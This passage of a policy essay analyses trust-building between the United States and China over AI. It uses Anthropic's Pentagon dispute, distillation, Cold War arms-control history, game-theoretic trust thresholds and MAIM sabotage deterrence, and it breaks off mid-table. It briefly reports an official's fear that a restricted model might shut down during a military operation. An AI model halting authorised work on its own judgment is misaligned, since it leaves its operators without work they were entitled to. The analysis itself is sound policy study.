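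CSET's definition has the same problem. It counts a signal as costly if the sender would lose something by backing down, but a reassuring signal must require a greater sacrifice from a greedy sender than from others. The brief's examples of company signals include the "system card" describing risks that OpenAI published with GPT-4, and Anthropic's decision to delay the release of its chatbot Claude. Anthropic gave up a possible head start, which is decent evidence that it was cautious. But OpenAI released ChatGPT in the meantime, so the United States gave up nothing, and a Chinese official could have learned very little about Washington from the delay. CSET warns that companies' motives may differ from their governments'.

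### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the American government penalised Anthropic, an American AI company, for trying to restrict the military's use of its AI. Anthropic's contracts with the military prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered in January that AI contracts should permit any lawful use. On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept. Anthropic refused. On March 3 Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon then ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days.

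Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) notes that no American company had received this designation before. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court the government typically reserves it for companies from countries it regards as adversaries.

Hegseth had made the designations under two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which ruled differently. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that a heavily restricted model might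 shut down during a military operation. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree.

A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that Anthropic meant what it said. The company says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business and damaged its reputation shortly before it planned to sell shares to the public. A company that only wanted to look principled would probably have given in.

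But Anthropic's principles had little to do with China. The ban on mass surveillance protected Americans. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons because it thought AI was not yet reliable enough to control them safely, and that objection would lapse once AI became reliable. So its refusal is weak evidence even of whether the company itself would help the United States fight China.

The Pentagon's response is better evidence about the state. Suppose the official thinks a security-seeking American government would insist on unrestricted use with probability 0.7, and a greedy one with probability 0.95. Trust would fall from 0.30 to 0.24. The drop is small because even a peaceful government's military would worry about a supplier that could veto its operations.

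Anthropic's refusal also did very little to reduce American military power. *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. The National Security Agency kept using Anthropic's Mythos model despite the ban, and officials were testing whether it could break into well-protected foreign networks. A former official said that shutting Mythos down would have been "unilateral disarmament".

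The Pentagon awarded AI contracts with a ceiling of $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. If each of the four had an independent 50 percent chance of refusing some military use, all four would refuse only about 6 percent of the time. Even if each had an 80 percent chance of refusing, the Pentagon would find a willing supplier more often than not. A company's restraint therefore limits the state only if its competitors adopt the same limits, or if its model can do something that theirs can't.

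A final victory for Anthropic wouldn't change this, because Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude and choose another AI provider (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). A defeat could do more to change how a rival interprets American companies. Anthropic argues in its petition that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). If other companies expected such punishment, they would be more likely to do what the government wanted, and Chinese officials would have better grounds for treating them as arms of the state. For now, the dispute is evidence that they are not arms of the state, since Anthropic publicly refused and then sued the government.

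### Calls to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call, according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026).

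The signatories gave up little by doing any of this. They asked for a policy but did not promise to stop working if they failed to get it. Executives might reply that a company can't slow down alone. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) similarly describes safe development as a collective action problem in which even well-meaning companies may be unable to adopt better practices alone. It suggests that signals can help by encouraging other companies to follow. But if well-meaning companies race because their competitors do, neither their racing nor their calls for a slowdown distinguish them from companies that only want to win.

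Amodei's essay also warned of "grave danger" if China took the lead in AI, and urged Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, replied that fearmongering and confrontation would only disrupt the governance of AI. CSET had warned that signals sent together can contradict one another, and the essay's two messages clearly did. An American company might ask for a slowdown because it feared AI or because it hoped to freeze its country's lead. A company that feared AI might also want to keep chips from China if it doubted that China would slow down, but one that hoped to freeze the lead obviously would, so Beijing had reason to suspect a new version of the Baruch Plan.

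President Trump responded the same week by calling the demands part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. His response gave Beijing more information than the essay did, because he could have slowed American AI and chose not to. But a security-seeking president who distrusted China would have made the same choice.

In November, Amodei set out a more detailed plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The plan would require outside testing, let the government block risky training, and make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If Congress adopted it, the United States would be slowing the companies that supply its own military. Beijing would learn something about the American government's intentions from that, but would still want to know whether the government's own projects also had to wait.

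### Distillation: company policy or state policy?

Americans face the same problem when they interpret Chinese companies' actions. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, September 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

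*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (Reuters, November 2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the Americans that July. An unnamed US official said Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people who knew the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Some of the users were clearly part of the Chinese state. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reported that researchers had used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to help build military AI. The evidence came from more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, some collected by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group. According to *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026), training on the US models' outputs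 is appealing because it produces small, specialised models that can run locally, without the computing power a frontier model needs.

This is good evidence that American AI ends up helping the Chinese military. It is weaker evidence about how China intends to use its military, because a peaceful country's armed forces would also want the best tools available. Suppose an American official with a trust of 0.30 thinks a security-seeking China would tolerate distillation with probability 0.85, and a greedy one with probability 0.95. Learning that China tolerates it would lower the official's trust only to 0.28.

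If Beijing stopped the practice, the official would learn much more. On the same assumptions, a security-seeking China would stop it with probability 0.15 and a greedy one with probability 0.05, so trust would rise to 0.56, above the threshold of one half. Stopping would be the Chinese state's own choice, and it would slow the country's companies and military researchers. Most company signals lack that combination. These numbers imply that neither type of government would be likely to stop, and officials who have just defended distillation as normal would find it embarrassing to do so.

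Compliance would also be fairly easy to check by the standards of AI agreements. Distillation happens on American companies' servers, so OpenAI and Anthropic could look for suspicious patterns of use, although developers can hide behind false accounts and intermediaries. The remaining danger is that a company might ignore an order Beijing gave in good faith. American officials would then have to decide whether the Chinese government had lied or had failed to control its companies. India faced a similar question about Pakistan's government and its army after Kargil.

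Americans would probably assume that the government had lied. Many already see Chinese companies as subject to Party control. That view corresponds to the top row of the table of company behaviour, where a single company that presses ahead can lower trust from 0.30 to 0.10.

### How governments interpret foreign companies

The little evidence there is suggests that Chinese officials often read American companies in the same way. AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory that learned to play the board game Go better than any human, made a strong impression on the Chinese military. Patell and Guest quote a 2025 study by Xiao, which found that Chinese military researchers "consistently drew connections" between DeepMind's abilities and American state power. They made this link even though DeepMind was based in London and AlphaGo only played Go, so they would very likely make it for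 a company that sells to the Pentagon.

In August 2026, UNN's *Китай дедалі більше хвилюється щодо ШІ-моделі Mythos перед самітом Трампа і Сі*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report, described Beijing as seeing Anthropic's Mythos and other American models as potential offensive weapons. Anthropic was in court against the Pentagon at the time, but the dispute evidently did not convince Beijing that the company's models were harmless.

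Even if Beijing is wrong to think that Washington directs American AI companies, its concern about the danger may be reasonable. Patell and Guest argue that the US government could buy powerful AI from companies that remain independent, and might also become more closely involved with them. But it would be a mistake to treat each product launch as evidence of what Washington intends.

The state that receives a signal isn't a single actor either. Walsh (2007), in *Do States Play Signaling Games?*, makes this criticism of Kydd's account of Gorbachev. Kydd showed that Soviet concessions changed American opinion. Walsh examines what happened next, when officials and members of Congress who could block a policy had to agree on a response, and finds that the outcome varied by issue.

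On security, the administration of George H. W. Bush and the Democrats in Congress largely agreed. Both wanted a united Germany inside NATO and were willing to reassure Moscow to get it. In 1990 NATO invited its former enemies to send permanent representatives, promised to scrap its nuclear artillery, and declared nuclear weapons a last resort. There was no such agreement on economic aid. The State Department wanted generous help for the reforming governments of eastern Europe, while the Treasury secretary, Nicholas Brady, feared that the money would be wasted if those governments reformed their politics but not their economies. The president worried about the budget deficit. Bush offered Poland a $100 million fund for private business and $15 million to clean up pollution in Krakow, a programme that he and his national security adviser later called "embarrassingly meager". A Senate committee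 approved $1.2 billion over three years for Poland and Hungary.

Both responses followed the same Soviet signals, so a difference in trust can't explain why one was warm and the other grudging. Walsh explains the difference by separating what officials believe from what they want. Repeated signals can bring officials' beliefs closer together. Suppose a hawk's trust is 0.10, a dove's is 0.40, and a security-seeking state is four times as likely as a greedy one to make a particular concession.

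| | Hawk's trust | Dove's trust |
|---|---|---|
| Before any concession | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| After one | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| After two | 0.64 | 0.91 |

The dove is ready to cooperate after one concession, but the hawk would block cooperation until the second. However, no number of concessions would have persuaded an official who accepted that Gorbachev was sincere but didn't want to spend the money.

The case is a limited test because Walsh had good sources on American decisions but not on Soviet ones, and because the aid was mostly for Poland and Hungary. The case still explains why a rival may misread a response. A Soviet official who took the small sums as a sign of American mistrust would have been wrong, since the deficit mattered more.

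Companies' commercial interests add to the disagreement over China policy. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China whether China is security-seeking or greedy. Restricting those sales, as Anthropic wants, would help Anthropic against Chinese competitors whatever it believes about Beijing. The companies' lobbying affects how Washington responds to a Chinese concession, but it is weak evidence of how Washington interpreted that concession.

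American officials have also contradicted one another over Anthropic. In July the Air Force told its contractors to remove the company's products from weapons and control systems by September 1, and within a month told them they could ignore the order for now. In early September a top Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, described the administration as not entirely aligned on the company. An analyst in Beijing who took any one of these statements as American policy would have had to revise that conclusion within weeks.

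### Scientists and companies as go-betweens

Private actors can confuse matters, but they also carried useful messages during the Cold War. From 1957, American and Soviet scientists met privately at the Pugwash Conferences. At a meeting in 1962, scientists from both countries suggested monitoring a test ban with sealed, automatic earthquake detectors on each other's territory. The Soviet government adopted a version of the idea in its negotiations that December. The proposal didn't settle the argument over on-site inspections, but it gave diplomats something technical to discuss that neither government had to propose first.

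Technical experts also helped make the INF treaty work. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked like it from outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how experts developed a detector that could tell the two missiles apart by the neutrons they gave off. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no comparable test and that arms control specialists can't invent one without AI researchers.

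Many of those researchers now work for companies. In a report on preparing for AI emergencies, CNAS (2025) finds that expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a handful of companies and that the US government is struggling to catch up. To learn whether a limit on training would work, a negotiator might have to ask the companies that the limit would restrict. Those companies also hold the records that a rival would most like to see.

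There have been some attempts to use this expertise for diplomacy. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face joined academics to write *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), a report on steps that could reduce the risk of AI causing a conflict by accident. But the report lists no Chinese institutions among its contributors' employers, so it was mostly a discussion among Americans and people from friendly countries, whereas Pugwash was useful because Soviet scientists took part.

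Company researchers also have a conflict of interest that most Pugwash scientists did not. Nobody at the 1962 meeting stood to make a fortune if a rival laboratory had to stop testing bombs. A Chinese official who hears an American executive propose a limit has to ask whom it would hurt, as does an American listening to someone from Alibaba. This conflict matters less when the other side can check a claim itself. It can test a method for detecting large training runs, whoever paid for the research, but an executive's assurance about the Pentagon's plans can be no more reliable than the executive's knowledge of them.

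Soviet scientists needed their government's permission to attend Pugwash meetings, which made them less independent than their American colleagues but more informative about Moscow's views. If they floated an idea, the Americans could guess that somebody in Moscow was willing to consider it. American AI companies can say almost anything without official approval, so what they say reveals less about Washington's intentions. A company's promise would reveal more if Washington adopted it. If Congress wrote Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons into law, the Pentagon could no longer get around it by changing suppliers, and Beijing could interpret the limit as a decision by the American state.

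## Would a decisive AI lead raise the trust required?

During the Cold War, neither superpower could lose everything by trusting the other too much. Each had a second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that would survive a surprise attack and could then destroy the attacker. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) think such weapons were central to preventing total war between the two countries. If Gorbachev had been wrong to trust Reagan in 1987, the Soviet Union would have lost one class of missile, but thousands of other warheads would still have protected it from invasion.

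This protection probably made agreements easier. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable to each other.

Some analysts fear that a decisive AI lead would remove the protection of nuclear deterrence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes worries that advanced AI could find a rival's hidden submarines and mobile missiles, or build an impenetrable missile defence.

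*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formula to show how much depends on retaliation. Let π be the probability that a first strike destroys the other side's weapons, *D* the damage from retaliation if it fails, and *I* the upfront cost. Attacking pays only if the prize is worth more than

(*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π.

If *D* is 100 and *I* is 1, an attacker with a 10 percent chance of success needs a prize worth 910, while one with a 90 percent chance needs a prize of just over 12. The paper argues that the loser of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most mental tasks, would have no second strike.

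### A larger loss from misplaced trust

In the payoffs used so far, a state loses 1 when its rival exploits it. Let that loss be *L* instead. A security-seeking state with trust *t* that cooperates now gets 2*t* − *L*(1 − *t*) on average, and it still gets *t* if it defects. Cooperation pays when

*t* ≥ *L* / (1 + *L*).

| Loss from being exploited (*L*) | Trust threshold | Threshold if a security-seeking rival cooperates only nine times in ten |
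|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.95 | No level of trust is enough |

If the loss from being exploited is 5, the threshold rises from 1/2 to 5/6. In the earlier example, weak monitoring produced trust of 0.54, which is now far too low, but good monitoring produced 0.90, which is still enough.

The last column shows that fear also hinders cooperation more when the loss is larger. If a security-seeking rival has a one-in-four chance of defecting out of fear, a state could still cooperate with a loss of 1, but with a loss of 5 it would defect even if it were certain that the rival was security-seeking.

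Kydd's answer to low trust is a smaller first step, and this still works in principle. If the larger loss applies to the first step too, the stakes that separate the two types become

2*t* / (*L* − (*L* − 1)*t*) ≤ α ≤ 2*t* / (*L* − (*L* + 1)*t*).

When trust is 1/3, raising *L* from 1 to 5 shrinks the range of suitable steps from 0.67–2 to 0.18–0.22, so a government would need luck to find one.

### Why promises of restraint are hard to believe

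Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if it gained a decisive lead in AI. They want to prevent a rival from starting a war to stop American AI while the rival still can.

The power-shift problem is that a sacrifice that looks large today may be tiny compared with the gains from a decisive lead. In the model, the United States sends a signal and its rival chooses whether to attack. If the rival doesn't attack, the United States gains the lead and decides whether to exploit it. Suppose a war would leave the United States worse off by 3, and a greedy American government would value exploiting the lead at 10. A security-seeking government would accept a sacrifice of up to 3 to send a signal that prevented the war. A greedy one would accept up to 13, because it would avoid the war and get the lead as well. A greedy government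 would therefore have more reason to make any sacrifice that a security-seeking one would accept.

Kydd's theory depends on security-seeking states being more willing than greedy ones to give something up for cooperation, and this reverses that condition. The model of a rising state has the same problem. If exploiting a trusting rival later is worth 10 to a greedy state, no first step can fully distinguish security-seeking states from greedy ones unless trust is already at least 0.40. If it is worth 100, trust has to be at least 0.49. At 0.49, a security-seeking state facing the original payoffs would be almost ready to cooperate anyway.

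The type-shift problem is that a government's aims may change. New leaders take office, and existing leaders may want more once they can get it. A rival that correctly judged the American government in 2026 could still be wrong about the one that eventually had the lead. Let *p* be the probability that a security-seeking government turns greedy before it gains the lead. Patell and Guest show that even an otherwise fully convincing signal prevents war only if *p* is no more than the rival's loss from war divided by its loss from being dominated. If those losses are 1 and 5, *p* can't exceed 0.2.

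The same problem limits how long trust lasts. Suppose a state is certain that its rival is security-seeking today, but thinks there is a 5 percent chance each year that this will change. Its trust stays above 1/2 for more than thirteen years but falls below 5/6 in less than four years, about one American presidential term.

### What could make restraint believable?

Patell and Guest propose several remedies, some of which need technology that nobody has yet built.

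| Remedy | How it would reassure a rival | Does the technology exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Regular diplomacy | Gives fresh evidence that American aims have not changed | Yes |
| Officials with a record of restraint | Suggests what the government wants | Yes |
| More congressional control over first strikes and covert action | Makes it harder for a president to exploit a lead alone | Yes |
| Respect for other countries' sovereignty in the documents that define how AI models should behave | Models would refuse to help with an attack | Partly: developers can write the rule but can't guarantee obedience |
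| Chips that block threatening capabilities | The models would lack the abilities an attack needs | No |
| Escrow | A third party holds assets that the United States forfeits if it attacks | Mostly, if the assets are chips in a foreign data centre |
| Active shields | Weapons could fire only after an enemy attacked | No |
| Automatic degradation | An American first strike would shut down important American assets | No |

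The first three would help more with changing aims than with the size of the prize. To solve the power-shift problem, the penalty for exploiting a lead has to outweigh the gain. Even a greedy government would then hold back, so its rival would be safe without learning anything about its intentions.

Escrow could in principle impose a penalty that large. Under Patell and Guest's version, the United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country it didn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked, the host could seize or destroy them. But nobody knows how many chips would be enough, and a country whose AI had made it much richer might not mind losing them. It might also take them back by force, unless the host destroyed them first.

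An active shield would have to detect on its own whether an enemy had attacked. Its owner would have a reason to fool it into firing first, and an enemy to fool it into staying locked. The shield would also reassure nobody if the rest of the American arsenal had no such limits. Patell and Guest think a geographical limit would be easier, since a missile that switches itself off over Chinese territory only has to detect its own location.

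Automatic degradation has a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Triggering a device that cut power to American military data centres would have to require much stronger evidence than a complaint, because China could gain a lot by faking an American attack. The United States might also build new AI systems without the device.

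Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that Washington would accept such limits today. They are more hopeful about cases in which the rival isn't sure it faces a decisive lead. Suppose Chinese officials see a 30 percent chance that such a lead is possible, a 60 percent chance that the United States would get it first, and a 50 percent chance that it would then use the lead against China. Multiplied together, these give a 9 percent chance of domination, well below the 20 percent at which war became worthwhile in the earlier example. If the officials were sure that the United States would get the lead, the chance would be 50 percent. Modest gestures could be enough to prevent a war in the first case but not in the second. Even so, preventing a war takes much less trust than accepting limits on AI.

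### Sabotage as an alternative to trust

Others would rely on threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which rivals would sabotage any state's bid for dominance through AI. They could start by secretly spoiling training runs, then move to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. Knowing this, no state would try. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that no state can trust a rival not to use superintelligence against it, so each will want the ability to stop the other's project anyway.

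In the model, sabotage reduces the trust required but doesn't eliminate the need for it. Suppose successful sabotage limits the victim's loss to 1 instead of 5. If it works half the time, the average loss is 3 and the threshold is 0.75. If it works nine times in ten, the average loss is 1.4 and the threshold is 0.58. But sabotage might start a war. If the nine-in-ten sabotage also had a 20 percent chance of starting a war that added a loss of 20, the average loss would rise by 4 and the threshold would be 0.84, slightly higher than without sabotage.

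MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens a state that is still developing AI. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr says this inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to strike first and escape retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is a form of preemption and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

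It would also be hard to know when to attack. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that a missile launch is unmistakable but AI improves in small steps, none of which obviously justifies an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest drawing the line at fully autonomous AI research, in which large numbers of AI systems design their own successors. They also argue that a vague line can deter, as American threats to answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons seem to have done. But their line would be harder to spot if autonomy arrived gradually. Anthropic's own staff disagreed in 2026 about how much of the company's speedup was due to AI, so foreign spies would have trouble telling when people had stopped doing the research.

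The threat may not be believable either. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. The American nuclear threats that Hendrycks and Khoja cite would also apply to a Chinese cyberattack on American data centres if it did enough damage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that better security could make covert sabotage impossible, and that relying on missile strikes alone to back the threat would be dangerously unstable. A state might also ignore a believable threat, because giving up its project would leave it about as badly off as losing the project to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage would still slow such a state down and make its intentions plain.

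*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that MAIM works only if each side can see and reach the other's projects. Mazarr recommends nearly the opposite, a plan in which the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects while each hid, dispersed and strengthened its own. Each would also prepare its society to withstand AI attacks and keep the ability to retaliate. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise favour resilience modelled on what stabilised the nuclear rivalry.

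Resilience would reduce what a state could lose by trusting its rival, but achieving it by dispersing and hiding data centres would also make agreements harder to verify. Suppose this cut the loss from 5 to 2, lowering the threshold to 0.67, but raised the share of cheating that monitoring missed from 5 to 40 percent. A clean report would again raise trust only to 0.54, below the threshold, so both sides would have been better off with the larger loss and better monitoring. Protecting hospitals and power grids avoids this problem, since nobody needs to inspect them to count AI chips.

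### Is a decisive lead possible?

The strongest doubts that an AI lead would be decisive concern nuclear weapons. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a state with AGI could not reliably escape nuclear retaliation. A weaker state has many ways to deliver a bomb, including smuggling it into an enemy city in advance. Invading that state would be dangerous however good the invader's drones were, and it could resist blackmail over its vital interests. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney estimates a less than 10 percent chance that sole possession of superintelligence would give a decisive advantage.

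Even an unlikely decisive lead can raise the threshold substantially, because the threshold depends on the average loss. If the loss from a decisive lead is 5 and the loss from any other exploitation is 1, a 10 percent chance of such a lead raises the threshold only from 0.50 to 0.58. But if the loss from a decisive lead is 41, perhaps because the losing state would cease to exist, the average loss is 5 and the threshold is again 5/6.

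A lead might also be brief. Wildeford and Delaney estimated in April 2025 that China was about six months behind the United States, and thought it could probably steal American models if it wanted to. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that six months could be a very large gap if AI were doing research at machine speed. Whether it would be depends on how fast such research would go and whether the leader could keep its models secure.

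Even a large lead in software takes time to affect the physical world. Mazarr expects progress to be uneven across fields and many gains to take years because people have to test discoveries and manufacture goods. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, also thinks analysts can easily overstate the military advantages of moving first.

However, defenders are also slow to build new weapons. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the first Columbia-class submarine, part of the next generation of American nuclear forces. Construction began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class will serve until late in the century. If AI made it possible to track submarines, the navy could not quickly replace them. A rival's slow production therefore protects a state much more against weapons the rival has to build than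 against a cyberattack or better analysis of existing sensor data.

What governments believe may matter more than who is right. Mazarr wrote in February 2026 that, according to most reports, Chinese experts saw no moment of profound disadvantage approaching. By August, Beijing reportedly regarded Mythos and other American models as potential weapons. That view still falls well short of expecting domination. But if either government came to expect domination, it would need more trust to cooperate, even if Fearon was right.

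### Is there time for small steps?

Gorbachev's reassurance took years. He proposed abolishing nuclear weapons in January 1986 and announced troop cuts in December 1988. Nuclear forces changed so little in between that his early steps kept their value. In another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, observes that company decisions now change the competitive balance in AI within weeks or months, while arms control agreements with verification took years.

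Suppose trust starts at 1/3, and a security-seeking state is twice as likely as a greedy one to take each step.

| Steps taken | Trust | Enough if the loss is 1? | Enough if the loss is 5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | No | No |
| 1 | 0.50 | Yes | No |
| 2 | 0.67 | Yes | No |
| 3 | 0.80 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 0.89 | Yes | Yes |

If each step takes nine months to agree on, carry out and check, four steps take three years. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections that fully autonomous research would need months to years to produce superintelligence, though David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has argued that it could take days or weeks. On either view, governments that waited for such research to begin would probably be too late. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, which suggests that any limit the two sides agreed on would go out of date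 sooner.

Governments could save time by acting without negotiation, as Osgood recommended. The exchanges of June 1963 took only days, though partly because the two sides gave up so little. AI may also speed up verification, which Brundage wants governments to pursue. Starting early would help too, because a mistaken concession does less harm while neither side can gain a decisive lead, and a security-seeking state therefore needs less trust to concede something.

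A state could immediately begin sharing research on how to keep AI under control. Rendall and colleagues compare this to the American decision during the Cold War to tell the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which are locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They think sharing would signal a wish to cooperate, but the signal would be weak. By their own argument, no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so a greedy state would also have good reason to share the research. If a security-seeking state would share it with probability 0.8 and a greedy one with probability 0.7, sharing would raise trust from 1/3 to 0.36. Reaching 5/6 would take eighteen such steps, each providing independent evidence of the state's intentions.

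## What have US–China efforts on AI shown about trust?

Sharing safety research would be a modest step, and most of the steps the two governments have agreed on so far are even smaller. Between May 2024 and November 2026, their officials held talks on AI, their leaders took a common position on nuclear weapons, and the two governments promised to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. None of these steps required either side to give up weapons, chips or training runs.

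### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold official talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology companies. According to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026), the talks failed partly because the Americans wanted to discuss technical matters and the Chinese wanted a broader conversation. Seth Center, who led the American team, thinks China's "scripted" diplomacy doesn't suit a subject that changes so quickly. The Americans also had trouble working out whom to negotiate with, because several Chinese agencies share responsibility for AI.

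The US and China could not have learned much about each other's intentions from the Geneva talks, because a government loses nothing by attending a meeting. A greedy state would have gone too, if only to find out what its rival knew.

That November, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* traces the agreement to five years of unofficial talks between Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing. Diplomats call such meetings track two talks. The participants are academics and retired officials, who cannot make commitments for their governments. The United States gave up nothing in Lima because it had already adopted the policy in 2022. China conceded slightly more, since it had not publicly taken the same position before.

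### Three meetings in 2026

Official talks then lapsed until May 2026, when Xi and President Trump agreed in Beijing to restart them. American officials hoped to hold at least one round devoted to AI before Xi visited Washington in September. They also wanted a joint working group whose members had technical expertise and the authority to negotiate. After several delays, AI instead became one item in trade talks between the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and a Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called this the two countries' first AI dialogue under their trade consultations.

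The Washington summit produced more definite promises. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one replaces "AI" with "SI", for super intelligence. According to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed to the new term, but Beijing's version doesn't use it. Most researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people, so a government looking for a loophole could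 argue that a promise about it doesn't cover an ordinary targeting system. The change may, however, only reflect Trump's dislike of the word "artificial".

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after Washington tightened its chip controls. China's foreign ministry reported that Xi had called for coordination to prevent AI security risks and that Trump had called for cooperation on superintelligence. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the ministry described no specific safety mechanism. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, which he considered one of the main achievements of the trip.

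The leaders put more weight on their relationship than on any document. Ng reports that Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Trump told Xi that "as long as you and I are in charge" the two countries would never have a problem. Wheeler argues that trust begins with leaders who meet, so he would see this as promising. But he thinks trust matters because it makes a leader willing to accept a risk, as Gorbachev did with foreign inspectors. Neither Trump nor Xi has yet accepted a risk over AI. It may be too early to expect one, since the INF treaty came two years after Gorbachev's first summit with Reagan.

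Trust in a particular leader also ends when that leader leaves office. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, said the Washington summit's emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability more durable than personal diplomacy could.

### What was working by early December?

Few of these promises had visibly become working arrangements. On November 17, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had publicly said who would staff the incident channel, what counted as an incident, or what either side should do after an alert. Since then, neither appears to have announced that the channel is open or that the November exchange took place as a separate session. By contrast, the Board of Trade, which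 the leaders had also agreed to set up, held its first meeting by video on November 13.

| Step | What would count as compliance | Who could tell | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|---|
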